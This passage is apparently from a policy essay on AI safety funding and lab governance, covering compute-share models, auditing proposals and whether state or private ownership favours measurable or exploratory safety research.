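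*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's caution that safety's share of computing power does not measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. An alignment theorist may need little more than a laptop. If a government required every laboratory to spend 10 percent of its computing power on safety, the target would favour measurable work whether the state or a company owned the laboratory. The laboratory could comply by running its automated tests more often, without hiring any theorists.

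#### Gan's model

Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The starting shares are assumptions: 45, 50 and 5 percent. The pace at which the laboratory learns about safety, relative to its pace at the start, is

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

where *s* is safety's share. Doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and a laboratory with no dedicated safety computing would still learn at half the original pace, for example by studying models already in use. These numbers are also assumptions, but they fit the point that computing power and safety research are only loosely connected.

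Extra computing for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows new models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better products. In Gan's baseline, once capability research's share of computing passes 64 percent, it becomes the better source regardless of how much computing customers could use. Anthropic's 73 percent is above that threshold, but it includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be lower.

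The model also gives a reason to care whether safety work can be told apart from capability work. Gan considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works, and tests 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, this ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with the best choice an informed regulator could make among the rules tested. When safety work does advance capability, the increase can reach 5.9 points, even with a small budget. In that case, learning whether the two kinds of work overlap would remove the whole increase, while learning whether safety research is generally weak would not reduce it.

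#### Why the categories are hard to check

Safety and capability research overlap a good deal, since a training team can use interpretability findings to improve a model. The two are hard to audit separately at Anthropic because it plans its computing as a single pool "rather than by individual workload", according to its filing.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter system for checking whether companies have slowed down. Companies would log all their workloads, publish a breakdown every two weeks and let an outside auditor check it. They would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects they had labelled as non-capability work. Any research that improves capability would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety.

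Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define the boundary precisely, and warn that companies might game it. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large change, such as the drop in capability work from 66 to 20 percent of computing in their example. But if the error applies to total computing, it is larger than the 4 percent that their example gives to other research. An overseer could confirm that a laboratory had slowed down without knowing whether its safety research had grown or shrunk.

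The strict definition could also discourage useful work. If interpretability researchers helped the training team, their computing might count against the laboratory's limit on capability research. Managers would then have a reason to keep the two teams apart, as would managers of a state-owned laboratory under the same rule.

Better access for outsiders would help only partly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A state programme would probably redact similar evidence for national security, so neither companies nor states offer outsiders a clear view of exploratory work.

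### Proposals for state control

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially. Each company's research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and its data centres would become a regulated utility. Staff would receive civil service pay.

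This would remove some of the pressure towards capability research. Schneier and Sanders object to rival companies' ever larger training runs, and would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. They also want the laboratories to aim for useful AI instead of systems that replace people. But they do not say who would choose between lines of safety research. A laboratory director who had to show Congress that AI was useful would probably count users and applications, as the Genesis Mission's managers planned to. Work on alignment theory would not increase either number.

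Other proposals, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's 50 percent public stake, would change ownership but leave management largely the same. President Trump has discussed taking stakes in the large AI companies, and OpenAI offered the government 5 percent, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). A shareholder with 5 percent would have little say over research. If the government promised voters a dividend, it would also care about the company's revenue, as every other investor does.

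A government could also gain control gradually without owning anything, and since 2024 some governance researchers have considered this more likely than full nationalisation. It might start with inspections and reporting rules, then decide who may work on the most powerful models or how companies may use their chips. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

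The table gives the likeliest answers to two questions about each arrangement. Most are inferences, because these plans are mainly about money and control.

| Arrangement | Who would choose research topics | What they would report, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | Executives and research leaders | Revenue, products and model rankings, to investors |
| Small public stake | The same people | The same figures, plus a dividend, to investors and the government |
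| 50 percent public stake | Executives, with as much government influence as the voting rules allow | Revenue and public benefits, to both owners |
| Gradual control | Company managers, within official limits | Test results and compliance, to agencies |
| Public laboratory | A director and the overseeing agency | Public uses and costs, to Congress |

Gradual control may favour measurable safety work the most. Agencies would need evidence that a company had met their rules, and tests of dangerous capabilities provide it. Investors would still want revenue. Exploratory researchers might have to satisfy both agencies and investors, even though neither group had asked for their work.

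Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes all these forms of ownership, arguing that markets reveal which ideas work and that under public ownership officials would have to choose "which technical solutions get developed". This is a good objection for products, because customers can compare them and stop paying for the bad ones, but it is weaker for alignment theory, which nobody buys. Company executives already choose which alignment ideas to fund, and customers cannot easily tell whether they have chosen well.

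However, competition protects unusual research by letting researchers who lose support at one company look for it at another. Anthropic's interpretability group was still growing while OpenAI was dissolving its superalignment team. If a government merged the laboratories, a single director's mistake could end a line of research everywhere. Several public laboratories with separate budgets would provide some of the same protection, as would outside grants.

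### Which differences depend on ownership

A public laboratory can justify funding research that mainly helps its rivals, or a study of harm that might embarrass a company, because it can count benefits to people outside the laboratory. Private managers need some other reason to pay for such work. This gives state laboratories an advantage, particularly in research on how models affect people after release.

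Ownership also affects how a laboratory can make promises. ARIA's ten-year protection from closure is much stronger than OpenAI's pledge, though a company could write something similar into its governing documents. Most public research depends on yearly budgets, and most company research on the support of a few executives, so neither the state nor a company automatically provides the long commitment that exploration needs in Manso's model.

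Many of the other differences come from management. A state or a company can demand a score, set a date for a discovery or move chips to the training team before a deadline. Either can instead employ managers who understand the research, as Google DeepMind did when it reconsidered sparse autoencoders, and protect a budget for computing as well as salaries. States often have longer reporting chains, which make unexplained work harder to defend, but a company with impatient investors can be just as demanding.

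The evidence does not support the general claim that states favour measurable work more than companies do. Britain paid for alignment theory, and OpenAI broke up a team that was meant to work on long-term alignment. But nobody has sorted comparable samples of state and company projects into measurable and exploratory work, so there is also no proof that companies favour measurable work more.

A change of owner at a single laboratory would be a better test. If a government took over Anthropic but kept the interpretability group's leaders, chips and reporting duties the same, the group's research would probably change little in the first year. If the government then tied the group's budget to an annual score and its work became narrower, the new rule would be a more likely cause than the change of owner, and a private owner could have imposed the same rule.
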